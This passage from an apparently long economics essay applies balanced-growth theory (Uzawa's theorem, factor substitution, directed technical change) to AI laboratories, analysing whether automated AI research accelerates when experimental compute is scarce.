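In one version, D is the fraction of life that people spend at work instead of in school. As people study longer, D falls. This raises effective labor and lowers effective capital, as if educated workers needed more machines.

Suppose that p is 4, q is 3 and machines become 0.8 percent cheaper each year. On the balanced path, D falls by 0.8/4, or 0.2 percent a year. If people initially spend 15 percent of their lives in school, they spend about 25 percent after sixty years. D⁴ falls by 0.8 percent a year, which cancels the increase in B. Capital's share stays at one third, and cheaper machines add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

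People have a reason to study for exactly this long, because more effective capital raises the return to education. Grossman and colleagues get a similar result when people decide whether to train as managers. In a more realistic version with overlapping generations, years of schooling rise by the same amount each year, much as they did over long periods of American history.

But the offset has to be exact. Grossman and colleagues prove that balanced growth essentially requires a production function of this form, and they acknowledge that this is a knife-edge restriction. Economists accept similar restrictions on preferences in growth models. Still, nobody has measured p and q. If p and q stayed the same but machines became 2 percent cheaper each year, people would spend 37 percent of their lives in school after sixty years.

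Schooling also cannot keep rising at this pace forever. Even in the slower example, people would spend more than half their lives in school after about 265 years. If schooling stopped rising while machines kept getting cheaper, labor's share would start to rise.

This resolution does not contradict Uzawa's theorem. Casey and Horii point out that the total multiplier on capital, including the effect of schooling, is constant.

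### A third input with a unit elasticity

Casey and Horii add an input, X, that has an elasticity of substitution of one with capital. They use natural resources, by which they mean land and fossil fuels. The production function becomes

Y = F((BK)^β × (MX)^(1−β), AL)

Capital and natural resources form a bundle, in which β is capital's share and M is the multiplier on resources. The elasticity of substitution between the bundle and labor can be below one.

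On a balanced growth path, the bundle has to grow as fast as output. Let b, m and a be the growth rates of the multipliers on capital, resources and labor, and let g, x and n be the growth rates of output, resources and the workforce. Casey and Horii derive a "technology condition," which in growth rates is approximately

β(b + g) + (1 − β)(m + x) = g = a + n

Effective capital can grow faster than output if effective resources grow more slowly than output. Because the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, their income shares stay constant as capital replaces resources.

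In the American data, capital receives 28.5 percent of income and natural resources 9 percent, so β is 0.76. Land is constant and the use of fossil energy grows by 0.85 percent a year, which gives x = 0.38 percent. The official price data give b = 0.80 percent. Effective capital therefore grows by 3.75 percent a year. If m is 0.04 percent, effective resources grow by 0.42 percent, and the bundle grows by

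0.76 × 3.75 + 0.24 × 0.42 = 2.95 percent

This matches the growth of output and of effective labor. A σ of 0.6 between capital and labor implies an elasticity of 0.56 between the bundle and labor.

Other combinations of b and m fit equally well:

| Capital-augmenting progress (b) | Resource-augmenting progress (m) | Labor-augmenting progress (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57% | 1.93% |
| 0.40% | 1.30% | 1.93% |
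| 0.80% | 0.04% | 1.93% |
| 1.20% | −1.23% | 1.93% |
| 2.00% | −3.76% | 1.93% |

The top row is the ordinary version of Uzawa's theorem for several inputs. Every row implies the same output, inputs and factor shares, so distinguishing them requires separate evidence, in this case the price of machines.

The bottom row uses the price series from Grossman and colleagues. It implies that natural resources became 90 percent less productive over sixty years, which is hard to believe. With resources at 9 percent of income, capital-augmenting progress can be at most about 0.8 percent a year without such a decline. For progress of 2 percent a year, resources would need to receive about 16 percent of income. This resolution therefore works with the official prices but not with the faster price fall in the Grossman series.

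Casey and Horii's explanation also requires a long-run elasticity of one between capital and resources, and the evidence for this is at best suggestive. They cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity between capital and energy was close to one in North America and about 0.8 in Europe. For land, most of the estimates near one come from studies of housing, which may not represent the whole economy. If the elasticity were 0.8, resources would become more expensive relative to capital, and their share of income would rise from 9 to roughly 13 percent over sixty years. An elasticity close to but not equal to one is therefore compatible with roughly steady growth for decades, but not with permanently balanced growth. Casey and Horii accept that the puzzle remains if no input has an elasticity of one with capital. In that case, they suspect the problem may come from adding up very different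 machines, many of them newly invented, into a single quantity of capital.

The technology condition would be an unlikely coincidence if b and m came from outside the economy. The 2022 paper therefore adds firms that choose which technologies to improve. If capital-augmenting progress is too slow, the bundle becomes scarce relative to effective labor, and firms do more research on capital. In simulations with American data, the economy moved slowly from a wide range of starting points to a balanced path with positive capital-augmenting progress.

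### Machines that improve and take over tasks

Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, assume that all technological progress occurs in machines. Machines can get better at tasks they already perform or take over tasks from workers. When σ is below one, these two kinds of progress have opposite effects on capital's share, which Jones and Liu call a "tug of war." They show that this can result in a balanced growth path that satisfies Uzawa's theorem.

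For example, suppose output requires a fixed set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between them. Machines initially perform 40 percent of the tasks and become 0.8 percent more productive each year, and capital grows as fast as output. Without automation, capital's share would fall, because the tasks that machines perform would become cheap relative to those that people perform. For the share to stay constant, the fraction of tasks that machines perform has to grow by (1 − 0.6) × 0.8, or 0.32 percent a year, reaching 48 percent after sixty years.

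Automation spreads the same capital over more tasks, which cancels the improvement in each machine. It also leaves workers with fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor. The result is the same as if the number of workers had risen by 46 percent over the sixty years. Technical change therefore looks purely labor-augmenting in the production function, although every invention was a better machine or a new use for one.

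Growth in this example is only roughly steady, rising from about 0.5 to 0.75 percent a year. The example also requires automation to keep pace with improvements in machines, but nothing in it ensures this. The offset would have to end within three centuries, when machines would perform every task.

### A higher elasticity in the long run

The remaining resolution is that σ is below one in the short run but equal to one in the long run. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, assume that firms can choose between technologies that make better use of capital and technologies that make better use of labor. For example, a company could move its customer support from telephone to a website, which would change how much its computers and employees contribute. Switching is costly, so firms do it gradually.

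Suppose making capital 1 percent more productive always means making labor half a percent less productive. On a graph of the logarithms of A and B, the available technologies then form a straight line. If σ is below one, firms adjust until capital's share reaches the level set by the slope of the line, here one third. The same happens on Kennedy's frontier, except that there firms choose how fast each input's productivity improves, while here they choose its current level.

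This choice explains why the elasticity differs between the short and long run. Suppose σ is 0.5 for a given technology and the rental price of machines falls by 10 percent relative to wages. Firms at first use about 5 percent more machines per worker, and capital's share falls from 33.3 to 32.2 percent. Because capital's share is too low, firms switch to technologies that make labor more productive and capital less productive, and these technologies need more machines per worker. They end up using 11 percent more machines per worker than before the price change, and capital's share returns to one third. The long-run production function is therefore Cobb-Douglas, and growth can be balanced however fast machines improve.

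The long-run elasticity equals one only because the example assumes a straight line. With a line of a different shape, it would still be higher than the short-run elasticity. Charles Jones, who wrote the 2004 proof of Uzawa's theorem with Scrimgeour, gave a reason for the straight line in 2005. In his account, researchers discover ideas at random, and each idea has one productivity for capital and another for labor. If the two are independent and follow Pareto distributions, productive ideas become rarer by a fixed percentage for every 1 percent increase in either productivity. Suppose that percentage is about 5 for capital and 10 for labor. An idea that is 1 percent better for capital and half a percent worse for labor is then equally rare, which gives the straight line in the example.

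*A new class of production functions* shows that slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn his result. For example, the two productivities of an idea might well be related, because a good production method often saves both machines and workers.

Long-run estimates of σ are a more direct problem. Casey and Horii read Chirinko's survey and later studies as evidence that σ is below one in the long run too. The estimates may be below one because they cover periods too short for firms to finish changing their technology, but this explanation would be more convincing if estimates approached one over longer periods. León-Ledesma and Satchi find that their model matches short- and medium-run movements in the American labor share well. This supports the idea that firms adjust gradually, but it does not establish that long-run σ is exactly one.

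### Labor's share since 2000

The fall in labor's share is a test of whether any of these balanced paths still describes the United States. In the model of Casey and Horii, labor's share stays constant as long as machines become cheaper at their usual rate, and it changes only when prices depart from that trend. With their American numbers,

Labor's share = 1/(1 + 0.6 × d^(−0.6))

where d is the actual level of capital-augmenting technology divided by its trend level. If machines are so expensive that d is 0.9, effective capital is scarce, and labor's share is 61 percent instead of 62.5 percent.

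The relative price of investment goods was below its trend before 1975 and rose well above it in the early 1980s. The model therefore implies a high labor share in the 1960s and early 1970s and a low one in the 1980s, which matches the data. But labor's share began to fall again in the early 2000s, when the price was close to its trend. Casey and Horii conclude that machine prices can explain the movements between 1960 and 2000 but not the later fall. They suggest market power or trade as more likely causes.

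Grossman and colleagues are less ready to rule out machine prices. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that machine prices fell about 1 percentage point a year more slowly after 2000. In their overlapping-generations simulations, a permanent slowdown of that size might account for much or all of the rise in capital's share. In the formula above, the same slowdown would lower labor's share by almost three points over twenty years. Both studies imply the same direction of effect, so they differ partly on whether the slowdown happened, which again depends on the price data.

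In Casey and Horii's figures, output, consumption, investment and capital still grew roughly in step through 2020. Factor shares, which were constant in Kaldor's list, no longer are, so whether growth is still balanced depends on whether balance requires constant shares. Grossman and colleagues leave open whether the change is a temporary fluctuation, a move to a new steady division of income or a permanent departure from stable shares. Some economists take it as evidence that σ is above one in the long run, but León-Ledesma and Satchi note disagreement about how to measure capital's share. If market power has increased, part of the income that labor lost is monopoly profit, from which we can infer little about σ or the direction of technical change. It is therefore reasonable to use the resolutions to explain a balanced path in the decades before 2000, but it is less clear that there has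 been one since.

### How much scarcity still predicts

Even if all three facts are correct, growth in the United States still requires labor-augmenting progress. In the model with natural resources, the multiplier on labor grows by 1.93 percent a year in every row of the table, just as in the ordinary theorem, and capital-augmenting progress comes in addition to this growth.

The prediction is much weaker for natural resources, which grow even more slowly than the workforce. The multiplier on them could grow by 2.57 percent a year or hardly at all, because their elasticity of substitution with capital is one. Whether technical change must augment an input therefore depends on both how scarce the input is and how easily the accumulable input can replace it.

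The same applies to an AI laboratory in which cognitive labor accumulates and experimental compute is scarce. If a third input, such as data or human judgment, had an elasticity of substitution of one with cognitive labor, steady progress could include better AI researchers as well as better use of chips. If AI researchers took over work that once required experiments, for example by predicting the results, better AI researchers could have the same effect as more compute. If laboratories could adjust their methods until the long-run elasticity between labor and compute was one, steady growth would not require progress to be compute-augmenting, however scarce chips became.

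## An AI laboratory whose labor multiplies faster than its compute

Three equations put an AI laboratory into the same form as the earlier economies:

R = F(L, BE)

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

L = A^γ

The laboratory combines cognitive labor L and experimental compute E to produce research effort R, with constant returns to scale. B multiplies compute and rises with compute-augmenting research progress. A now stands for algorithmic efficiency rather than a multiplier on labor. Research effort raises A at the rate dA/dt per year, and a higher A also raises L because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. All quantities start at one.

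| Exponent | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| φ | How past progress affects later progress | At 0.5, the same effort raises A half as fast, in percentage terms, once A has quadrupled |
| λ | The return to more effort at one time | At 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace |
| γ | How strongly better algorithms multiply AI labor | At 1, doubling A doubles L |

The equation for A comes from Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, which Cunningham and colleagues also start from. They report that φ is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, so each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* sets γ to one and, like the equations above, lets cognitive labor grow with the software while experimental compute stays fixed.

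### The ceiling on fixed compute

Suppose that B and E stay at one while AI labor multiplies. With equal weights, the CES function is

R = [½L^ρ + ½(BE)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. Effort can then never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) × BE. Forethought works through the case ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83 and a ceiling of 2^5, or 32.

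| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

Forethought applies the ceiling directly to the speed of progress, which amounts to setting λ to one. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only 5.7-fold.

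Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Like Whitfill and Wu, it notes that abundant researchers could run smaller and better experiments. It also notes that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while AI labor could grow by many orders of magnitude.

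The warning about extrapolation is sound, but smaller and better experiments are poor evidence for a high σ, because they raise B by getting more findings from the same chips. The ceiling describes what extra labor can do with existing research methods, whereas Forethought imagines researchers who also invent new ones. A laboratory could therefore speed up far more than 32-fold, even if σ were 0.83 or lower, if its researchers kept improving B.

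Because returns to scale are constant, the ceiling rises in proportion to B. With σ at 0.83, doubling B raises the ceiling from 32 to 64. The gain in effort is smaller when labor is finite. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 units of labor and one unit of compute gets 73 percent more effort from doubling B.

### How fast compute would need augmenting

If the shares of labor and compute in research cost are to stay constant, with neither share at zero, effective compute BE has to grow as fast as labor. The multiplier on compute must therefore grow at labor's growth rate minus compute's:

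g_B = g_L − g_E

Suppose AI labor grows tenfold a year and experimental compute doubles. B then has to grow fivefold a year. After two years, the laboratory has 100 times the labor and 4 times the chips, and each chip yields as much as 25 did before, so research effort has grown 100-fold. If research methods had not improved and σ were 0.5, effort would have grown only 7.7-fold, and compute's share of research cost would have risen from 50 to 96 percent.

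Li and Bental's formula covers a laboratory in which labor does not quite keep up with research effort. Suppose effort grows by 10 percent a month, the number of AI researchers by 8 percent and experimental compute by 4 percent. The multiplier on labor then has to grow by 2 percent a month and the one on compute by 6 percent. Since each input's price rises with its multiplier, the supply elasticity is 8/2 = 4 for labor and 4/6, or two thirds, for compute. The formula gives

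(growth of compute's multiplier)/(growth of labor's multiplier) = (1 + 4)/(1 + 2/3) = 3

As in the farming economy, this follows from how fast each input grows and does not explain why inventors would choose that direction.

The same split can arise even if the number of AI researchers grows as fast as effort, because many copies of one system may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the copies provides only 74 percent more effective labor, then 10 percent more copies a month provide about 8 percent more. The remaining 2 percent must again come from a growing multiplier on labor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls such a multiplier parallelization technology, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents so that one project can use more of them. Epoch AI thinks this technology has historically improved fast enough that a lack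 of research inputs was usually the bigger constraint, but that this could change if AI labor multiplies very quickly.

### When progress creates its own labor

So far, labor's growth rate has been taken as given. But AI labor grows because research effort improves algorithms, so its growth rate depends on everything else in the laboratory.

The growth rate of A is A^(φ−1) × R^λ. Since φ is below one, a higher A pulls this rate down and more effort pushes it up. The two effects cancel only if

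g_A = λ/(1 − φ) × g_R

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from each 1 percent of growth in effort.

Consider first a laboratory in which compute is no constraint, so that R = L. Labor grows at γ times the growth rate of A. Steady growth then requires

γλ/(1 − φ) = 1

If this product is 0.9, each 1 percent gain in A creates only enough labor for a further 0.9 percent gain, and growth fades. If it is 1.1, growth accelerates. With a fixed number of chips, steady growth is possible only if the product is exactly 1.

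When compute matters and σ is below one, even this exact value does not produce steady growth if B and E are fixed. Labor keeps multiplying for a while, but effort approaches its ceiling, and constant effort then produces smaller and smaller percentage gains in A. With φ at zero, for example, A would eventually rise by the same absolute amount each year.

Growth can continue if effective compute also grows. Suppose that experimental compute doubles each year and B grows by 50 percent, so BE triples. All new chips go to experiments, the return to research is one and σ is below one. The long-run outcome depends on γ:

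| γ | Annual growth of AI labor | Annual growth of A | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fades out | fades out | labor |
| 1 | threefold | threefold | neither |
| 1.5 | 5.2-fold | threefold | compute |
| 2 | ninefold | threefold | compute |

Only the laboratory with γ = 1 has constant interior shares, because labor and effective compute both triple. At 0.5, AI labor can't keep up with compute. At 1.5 or 2, labor outruns compute, and compute's share of research cost tends to one. The growth rate of A then follows in three steps:

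1. Effort becomes proportional to BE, so it grows at the rate g_B + g_E.
2. A steady growth rate of A requires g_A = λ/(1 − φ) × g_R.
3. Therefore g_A = λ(g_B + g_E)/(1 − φ).

Neither γ nor the amount of labor appears in the last line. Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 gives the laboratory far more AI researchers but does not change A's long-run growth rate. If B stopped improving, A would double each year instead of tripling.

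In Uzawa's economy, machines cannot keep outgrowing workers because they come out of current output. If machines start to grow faster than workers, output growth slows, and investment slows with it because it is a fraction of output. AI labor is not limited in this way. When γλ/(1 − φ) exceeds one, any steady growth in effective compute produces even faster growth in AI labor, so the theorem's first step, that the accumulable input grows exactly as fast as output, fails. Progress can then be steady without constant interior shares, and B can grow at any constant rate, including zero if the stock of chips keeps growing. The case for compute-augmenting progress then rests on speed, because without it algorithms can improve only as fast as the growth in chips allows.

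*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the same outcome for an economy in which machines can do all human work but need a fixed natural resource. If the resource is a gross complement, it eventually limits output, and its share of income rises to one.

If σ is close to one, a laboratory may take a long time to reach the point where more labor adds almost nothing. With σ at 0.83, compute's share is still only 75 percent when labor has grown 243 times as much as effective compute, so a 1 percent increase in labor would raise effort by a quarter of a percent. With σ at 0.5, compute's share at the same ratio would be 99.6 percent, and more labor would be almost useless.

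*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) first models a compute-bound case, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. In this case, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. When the model also includes human researchers, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them and compute, the same slowdown reduces the time horizon's growth rate by about 45 percent instead of 50. The model assumes that compute drives progress, so these figures illustrate the consequences of that assumption and are not evidence for it.

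### When progress feeds on itself

The product γλ/(1 − φ) describes a laboratory limited by labor alone. When compute also matters, 1 percent more labor raises effort by only labor's share of 1 percent. With B and E fixed, growth in A therefore accelerates when

(labor's share) × γλ/(1 − φ) > 1

This is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, written in the notation used here. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as chips or human researchers.

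Passing the threshold does not guarantee lasting acceleration. If γλ/(1 − φ) is 4 and labor's share starts at one half, their product is 2 and growth accelerates. But labor and compute are complements (σ is below one), so labor's share falls as AI researchers multiply, and acceleration ends once that share reaches one quarter. By then, labor has grown 243-fold if σ is 0.83, but only threefold if σ is 0.5.

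Trammell and Korinek review estimates of the return to research, λ/(1 − φ): about one third for the economy as a whole, above one for AI software, and about 5 for semiconductors. With γ at one, acceleration would be impossible at the economy-wide value, and possible at the software value only if labor's share were high enough. They add that returns could be higher once AI does the research, since a laboratory can run copies of its best researcher, or one large, well-integrated system instead of many separate minds.

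Cunningham and colleagues investigated whether laboratories have reached the threshold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which implies a return to research of one. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. Each one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent, or the next point will take longer than the last.

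For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with little proven benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. This is below the threshold, even using a fourfold figure that they consider an overestimate. But they expect the gain per point to be rising.

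This result is sensitive to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. If coding agents have made effort grow faster than threefold, the threshold would be higher. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

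Their figures also suggest how much of the research budget would have to go to AI labor. They report that 1 percent more capability is worth about as much as 0.15 to 0.3 percent more AI researchers. On the same scale, 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 6.5 percent. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.15 to 0.3 gives a γ between about 1 and 2. If the return to research is one, AI labor's share would have to exceed one half when γ is 2, and even 100 percent would fall just short at the lower end. The lower number comes from old studies of different tasks, and the calculation leaves out algorithms that make AI researchers cheaper to run.

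Such savings add a second loop, because cheaper AI researchers can look for further savings. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which suggests that this loop is weak. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 percent speedup.

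### Revenue that buys more chips

If better AI also earns more money, the laboratory can buy more chips, and its compute starts to accumulate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives a general condition for accelerating growth when several inputs accumulate together. It uses a table showing how much a 1 percent increase in each input raises the annual additions to every other input. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops among the inputs, exceeds one.

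Suppose φ and λ are both 0.5, γ is one, and labor and compute each have a share of one half. If algorithmic efficiency, A, is 1 percent higher, the annual addition to A rises by 0.5 percent because of past progress and by 0.25 percent because of additional AI labor. The total of 0.75 percent is below the 1 percent needed for growth to accelerate. Suppose also that a 1 percent increase in A raises revenue by 1.2 percent, and the laboratory spends all of the added revenue on chips for experiments. The chips add another 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3 percent, which brings the total to 1.05 percent, so growth accelerates, although neither the additional labor nor the additional chips would be enough alone.

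In this example, chips would eventually grow faster than AI labor, so compute would no longer be the scarce input. This is easier for a single laboratory, which can outbid its rivals for chips, than for the whole industry, which has to wait for new factories. Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loop out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

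### Researchers that run on the same chips

AI researchers need compute to run, just as experiments do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the compute that runs them but leaves to future work how compute is divided between running researchers and other uses. The division matters because a laboratory short of experimental compute can free some up by running fewer AI researchers.

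Let N be the number of chips that run AI researchers, so that L = N × A^γ. The laboratory gets the most effort from its chips when moving one from researchers to experiments would make no difference. With equal weights, this happens when

N/E = (B/A^γ)^(1−σ)

If σ is below one, a laboratory shifts chips from AI researchers to experiments as the researchers improve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a laboratory splits two chips evenly between researchers and experiments. Each chip then becomes able to run 100 times as many AI researchers. Effort rises to 1.98 if the split stays the same, and to 3.3 if the laboratory puts 91 percent of its compute into experiments. Reallocation also doubles the ceiling on effort from 2 to 4, because almost all the chips can eventually go to experiments.

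Sharing chips also changes the growth rate that B needs. If the split between uses is constant, a larger supply of chips raises labor and experimental compute by the same percentage. Chip growth cancels out, and constant shares require

g_B = γ × g_A

For balanced growth, B must grow as fast as the number of AI researchers each chip can run, regardless of how fast the chip supply grows. Slow chip production limits the pace of research but does not by itself make its growth unbalanced.

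If the supply of chips keeps growing, constant shares no longer require one exact value of γ. Suppose φ, λ and γ are all 0.5 and the number of chips grows by 4 percent a month. If B also grows by 4 percent a month, algorithmic efficiency, AI labor, effective compute and research effort can all grow by 8 percent a month. If B grows by only 2 percent, compute becomes the limiting input, and algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by 6 percent a month. With these parameters, γλ/(1 − φ) is 0.5. If it were one or more, even fast growth in B would not produce steady growth with constant shares, because growth in the number of chips would make the labor loop accelerate.

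OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chips therefore moved toward AI labor, whereas the formula predicts that they move away from it as AI researchers improve if σ is below one. This is only weak evidence that σ is above one, because the formula applies to a laboratory that has already automated its research. OpenAI's agents were taking over work from people, whose labor needs no chips, and the agents' initial share of compute was probably very small.

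Forethought argues that labor can in principle replace compute completely, giving the extreme example of unlimited AI researchers who could do the mathematics of an experiment in their heads. But if those researchers run on the laboratory's own chips, this helps only when they can predict the result with less computation than the experiment would need.

### Algorithmic progress that makes experiments cheaper

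Better training algorithms may raise B without any deliberate effort to save experimental compute. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the equations, this means

B = A^θ

with θ equal to one. If every useful experiment must use a fixed fraction of the laboratory's compute, such as 1 percent, better algorithms make the models in the experiments more capable but don't increase the number of experiments. θ is then zero. It is 0.5 if every fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments.

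The table shows a laboratory with a fixed number of chips after a 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The split of compute between AI researchers and experiments does not change, γ is 1, σ is 0.5, and the return to research is 1.2.

| θ | Research effort | Compute's share | Long-run growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 99% | fades out |
| 0.5 | 18 | 91% | fades out |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | accelerates |

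When θ is 0.5, research effort no longer has a ceiling, but effective compute still grows more slowly than labor, and growth still fades. When θ is one, the two inputs grow at the same rate, and the laboratory behaves as if compute were no constraint. In general, for σ below one, growth on fixed chips accelerates in the long run only if the smaller of γ and θ, multiplied by λ/(1 − φ), exceeds one.

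If θ equals γ, algorithmic progress therefore provides exactly the compute-augmenting progress needed to keep shares constant. Researchers who care only about reducing the compute needed for training would also reduce the compute needed for experiments. An observer might then find that research progress was compute-augmenting even though nobody had been trying to save scarce experimental compute.

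The size of θ depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Forethought argues that experiments near the scale of the largest models cannot be essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers could run fewer experiments at that scale. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

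This is good evidence against an extreme version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. But the number of researchers also grew over those years, as did the scale of the runs, and the larger runs may have revealed improvements that small experiments would have missed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, rose 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If A measures efficiency at frontier scale and researchers experiment at small scale, these figures imply a θ of about 0.44. The laboratory would then need a return to research above 2.3 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips.

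Gundlach's finding also points to a limit on what better algorithms can do without more training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms. Improving A raises capability only until A reaches T. Experiments that use little compute could let a laboratory discover excellent algorithms for models that it doesn't have enough chips to train.

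### Data and human judgment

Making better use of compute may not help for long if another input is scarce. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labor, effective compute and human judgment, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between each pair. With one unit of each, effort is 1. Unlimited AI labor raises it to 1.5. Multiplying effective compute by ten as well raises it to 2.7, but no amount of effective compute can raise it beyond 3 because human judgment is still fixed at one unit.

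Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as one reason AI agents might help with only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise allows for research tasks that only people can do. If AI eventually learned these tasks, human judgment would become part of cognitive labor and stop being a separate constraint.

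Data could remain scarce for longer. Trammell and Korinek suggest that researchers may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job. Even many brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the economy to produce this information, and its supply would grow roughly in proportion to economic output, not algorithmic efficiency.

The evidence on data is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is data-augmenting, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress consists of better data. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering pretraining text, may be available only once. Data for later training stages may be easier to expand, and AI systems could help create it.

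Uzawa's theorem for several inputs applies here too. If research effort grows by 10 percent a month, experimental compute by 4 percent, useful data by 3 percent and the number of human experts by 1 percent, the multipliers on compute, data and experts have to grow by 6, 7 and 9 percent a month. Methods that let each expert guide more AI researchers would then have to improve fastest, even though experimental compute is also scarce.

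## Whether AI laboratories would choose to save compute

Growth with constant shares may require laboratories to get more and more out of each chip they use for experiments. But laboratories choose the most profitable research projects, whether or not those keep growth steady. Whether they would choose to save compute therefore depends on how much a compute-saving method is worth, how hard it is to find and who benefits from it.

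### What a 1 percent improvement is worth

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million a year on experimental compute and $40 million on cognitive labor. A method that gets 1 percent more out of each chip is worth $600,000 of extra compute, and one that makes each researcher 1 percent more productive is worth $400,000 of extra labor. The value of a small percentage improvement in either input is therefore proportional to that input's share of research cost. Firms on Kennedy's frontier weigh improvements the same way.

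The rule assumes that the laboratory minimizes its costs. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a laboratory buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on any other. If compute accounts for 60 percent of that laboratory's spending, 1 percent more compute raises effort by 0.6 percent. If a laboratory misjudges its inputs, its spending still reflects what it believes they are worth.

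*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025) puts compute's share at OpenAI between 59 and 75 percent. The lower figure comes from the company's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. The higher figure counts only research staff, but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. A 1 percent saving in compute was therefore worth 1.4 to 3 times as much as a 1 percent gain in researchers' productivity, even before AI labor became abundant. The true ratio may be higher, because a laboratory that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the market price values them at more than it pays.

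Suppose the laboratory initially splits a budget of $100 million evenly between AI labor and compute, and AI labor then becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute.

| | Before | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit of compute | 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Compute's share of cost | 50% | 76% | 9% |
| Value of 1% more from each chip | $0.50 million | $0.76 million | $0.09 million |
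| Value of 1% more from each researcher | $0.50 million | $0.24 million | $0.91 million |
| Research effort from the same budget | 1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the laboratory uses only 3.2 times as much labor per unit of compute, so most of its money now goes to compute and saving compute becomes more valuable. When σ is 2, it uses 100 times as much labor per unit of compute, and further improvements in AI labor become the better investment.

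If both kinds of improvement are equally easy to find, the laboratory with σ = 0.5 prefers compute-saving methods until each chip yields ten times as much as before, which brings both shares back to 50 percent. The laboratory with σ = 2 has no such turning point, as in Acemoglu's economy.

The incentive to save compute is much weaker if σ is only slightly below one. When σ is 0.83, making labor ten times cheaper raises compute's share from 50 percent to only 59 percent. Labor would have to become a thousand times cheaper for the share to reach 76 percent.

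### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues list only one attempt to measure σ in AI research, the study by Whitfill and Wu. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

The first version of the model has two inputs, labor and total research compute. Comparing compute per employee with pay relative to the price of compute gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

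In the second version, the inputs are labor and the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu measure that number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the larger standard error allows values up to about 0.7.

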